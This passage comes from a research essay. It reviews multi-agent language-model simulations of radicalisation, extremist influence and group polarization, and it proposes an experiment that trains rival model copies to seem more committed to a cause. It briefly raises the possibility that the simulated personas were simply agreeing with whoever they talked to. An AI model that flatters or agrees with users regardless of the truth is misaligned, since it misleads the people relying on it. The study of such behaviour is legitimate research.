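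Most of the measures rose sharply at first, then levelled off or fell. This does not look like a runaway spiral, but the design made one unlikely. The influencer held the most extreme position from the beginning. Its instructions had it rate supporters 100 out of 100 and opponents 0, and made it willing to spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief. It did not raise its demands as the persona moved closer to its position, and it could not reward the persona with trust or office. The persona also had little room to outdo the influencer, because every measure except money had an upper limit.

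The personas may have been agreeing with whoever they were talking to. To test this, Seckin and colleagues also asked about an unrelated belief, which stayed fairly weak, and a related one, which strengthened. They take this as a sign that the model has connected beliefs. But some of the related beliefs were close to paraphrases of the original beliefs. For example, one persona believed that time outdoors improves mental and physical well-being, and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote clarity. A model that was only being agreeable would probably agree with both.

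The answers about violence need particular caution. Changing the wording of the question about war changed the results, and 6 to 8 percent of the answers towards the end of the conversations included a statement that the speaker was an AI. Removing those answers did not change the main pattern, and repeating the main conversations with Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Seckin and colleagues stress that AI agents are not models of humans, so the experiment cannot show how a Jacobin or a Red Guard would have responded to the same pressure.

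### A few extremists in a larger group

Agents in a group have an audience, which a pair of agents lacks. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a group of 104 agents, each connected to about six others, and instructed a few of them never to change their position. These extremists resembled the believers in Centola and colleagues' simulation, but the agents around them were language models that exchanged messages and kept diaries, rather than agents following simple rules on a grid.

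In a simulated congressional election, five extremist agents backed an outsider candidate and insisted that the system was rigged. All the agents rated their attitudes on seven-point scales. When GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus played the agents, the average rating moved 2.8 or 2.9 points towards the extremists' position. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it moved 2.5 points in the first round, but the shift had shrunk to 0.9 by the fifth. How long extremists' influence on a group lasts can therefore depend on which model the group runs on.

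In a simulated banking crisis, the number of extremists barely affected how far the other agents moved towards panic. The average shift was 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. One extremist may be enough, since its messages can spread through the whole network. But we would see the same result if the extremists had no effect and the other agents panicked just from talking to each other. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey from before the agents had interacted, not with a crisis in which all 104 agents interacted without extremists. The simulated election has a similar problem. All four models started from the same set of ratings, so part of the shift may come from the way each model tends to answer such questions.

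One experiment compared versions of the prisoner's dilemma with and without extremists. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The extremists always refused to cooperate. Adding them reduced the rate of cooperation over five rounds from 95.4 to 83.0 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9 to 65.4 percent with GLM-4.7.

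If five of 104 agents stopped cooperating and the rest carried on as before, GPT-5.5's cooperation rate would drop to about 90.8 percent, so the other agents account for roughly 8 of the 12 percentage points of this fall. In the exchanges that Chen and colleagues reproduce, these agents usually cooperated in the first round, lost to an extremist, and then refused to cooperate with it. They were protecting themselves from an agent that had exploited them rather than competing to be harsher than it was.

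The agents in these simulations could not have outbid the extremists anyway, because the extremists already gave the highest or lowest possible rating on every scale and refused to cooperate in every round. An experiment on outbidding needs a measure on which a follower can go further than his leader, as Postyshev did when he disbanded party committees unprompted.

### More discussion without more polarization

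*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared each simulation with a matching one that differed by a single sentence in the agents' instructions. One simulation imitated Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents started with opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3 and discussed the question until they agreed. If they had polarized as the students did, their average would have moved from 1.5 towards 3.

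Without any added sentence, the average fell by 0.09 points, and in 21 of 24 runs it ended between 1 and 2. The researchers then added a sentence telling each agent that it would rather say what it really thought than end up in the middle. The agents took 6.2 turns per run instead of 2.5, but their final average was only 0.09 points higher than without the sentence.

A difference that small could easily be chance, but the results varied so much from run to run that they would also fit a true increase of about a third of a point. Telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up had the only clear effect, lowering the average by 0.23 points. The French students also had to reach agreement, so the need to compromise cannot by itself explain why the agents did not polarize.

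The agents were stating their opinions, not proving their loyalty, and they gained nothing by taking a stronger position than the others. Another simulation comes closer to a faction because it let agents punish one another. Four agents each received twenty credits per round, decided how many to put into a shared project, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

When Liu and colleagues told the agents that they were willing to spend to make a point, even at a loss, acts of punishment rose from 6.7 to about 22 per run. The agents gave 1.45 credits more on average, but slightly less often. Even without this instruction, 52 percent of the punishment fell on agents who already gave at least their table's average, and agents who had just been punished gave no more in the next round than the others. More punishment therefore did not mean that the group was consistently enforcing a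 higher standard.

In a third simulation, agents whose instructions said that they tend to copy the people around them gave more to a shared project than agents without that instruction. They already gave more in the first round (7.3 credits compared with 5.7), before they had seen what anyone else gave, so this initial difference came from the instruction and not from copying. Researchers could easily mistake such an effect for social influence. A convincing simulation of a purity spiral would have to show that agents harden their demands only after seeing their rivals' demands.

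### The missing experiment

El and Zou trained models to win approval, but the voters in their study did not judge loyalty or expect more over time. The other three studies let agents influence one another but did not train them. A direct test of a purity spiral would need to train rival agents by rewarding those that seem more committed than the others, and let the judge's expectations change.

Researchers could have several copies of one model play members of a small political group. Each round, the copies would all answer the same question, such as what to do about a member who missed an important vote. A judge would rank the copies by how committed they seemed to the group's cause, and training would make the higher-ranked answers more likely. Each copy would learn only from its own results, so the copies could diverge.

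The experiment would use two sets of copies of the original model. For the first set, people would read a sample of the original answers and say which writers they would trust. A judge trained on their choices would then stay fixed. For the second set, different people would read a sample of the latest answers after each round, and the researchers would retrain the judge on their choices. Everything else would be the same, including a penalty for drift, always measured from the original model.

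The researchers should ask people only whom they would trust, and see whether reading harsher answers makes them expect more. If the judge simply approved every answer above the latest average, the experiment would have a rising standard built into it.

A separate group of people would then rate the severity of the answers, without knowing which round or judge they came from. The possible results would support different explanations:

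| Severity with the fixed judge | Severity with the updated judge | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Keeps rising | The standard rises as agents meet it |
| Keeps rising | Rises at the same rate | The original judge already preferred excess |
| Levels off | Levels off at the same point | People did not come to expect more |
| Levels off | Falls | People tired of severity and chose milder answers |

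Retraining a judge could also change its scores by accident. To check for this, researchers could add a third set of copies and retrain its judge just as often, but always on people's choices among the original answers. If severity kept rising there too, the latest answers could not be the reason.

The same experiment could test other parts of the theory. In some runs, the agents could accuse one another, to test whether those that had just ranked low made more accusations, as the insecure denouncers in the Moscow factories did. In others, the researchers could remove the lowest-ranked copy after each round and track each survivor, to separate changes in individual copies from the effect of the removals.

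A rougher version would need far fewer resources. Researchers could take El and Zou's simulated voters, show them the previous round's winning statements before each vote, ask which candidate is more committed, and repeat the training ten times. However, reading harsher statements might raise a crowd's standard for commitment without having the same effect on GPT-4o mini, which simulates the voters. Researchers could check this before training anything by asking the same simulated voters to judge one moderate statement before and after they read a batch of extreme ones.
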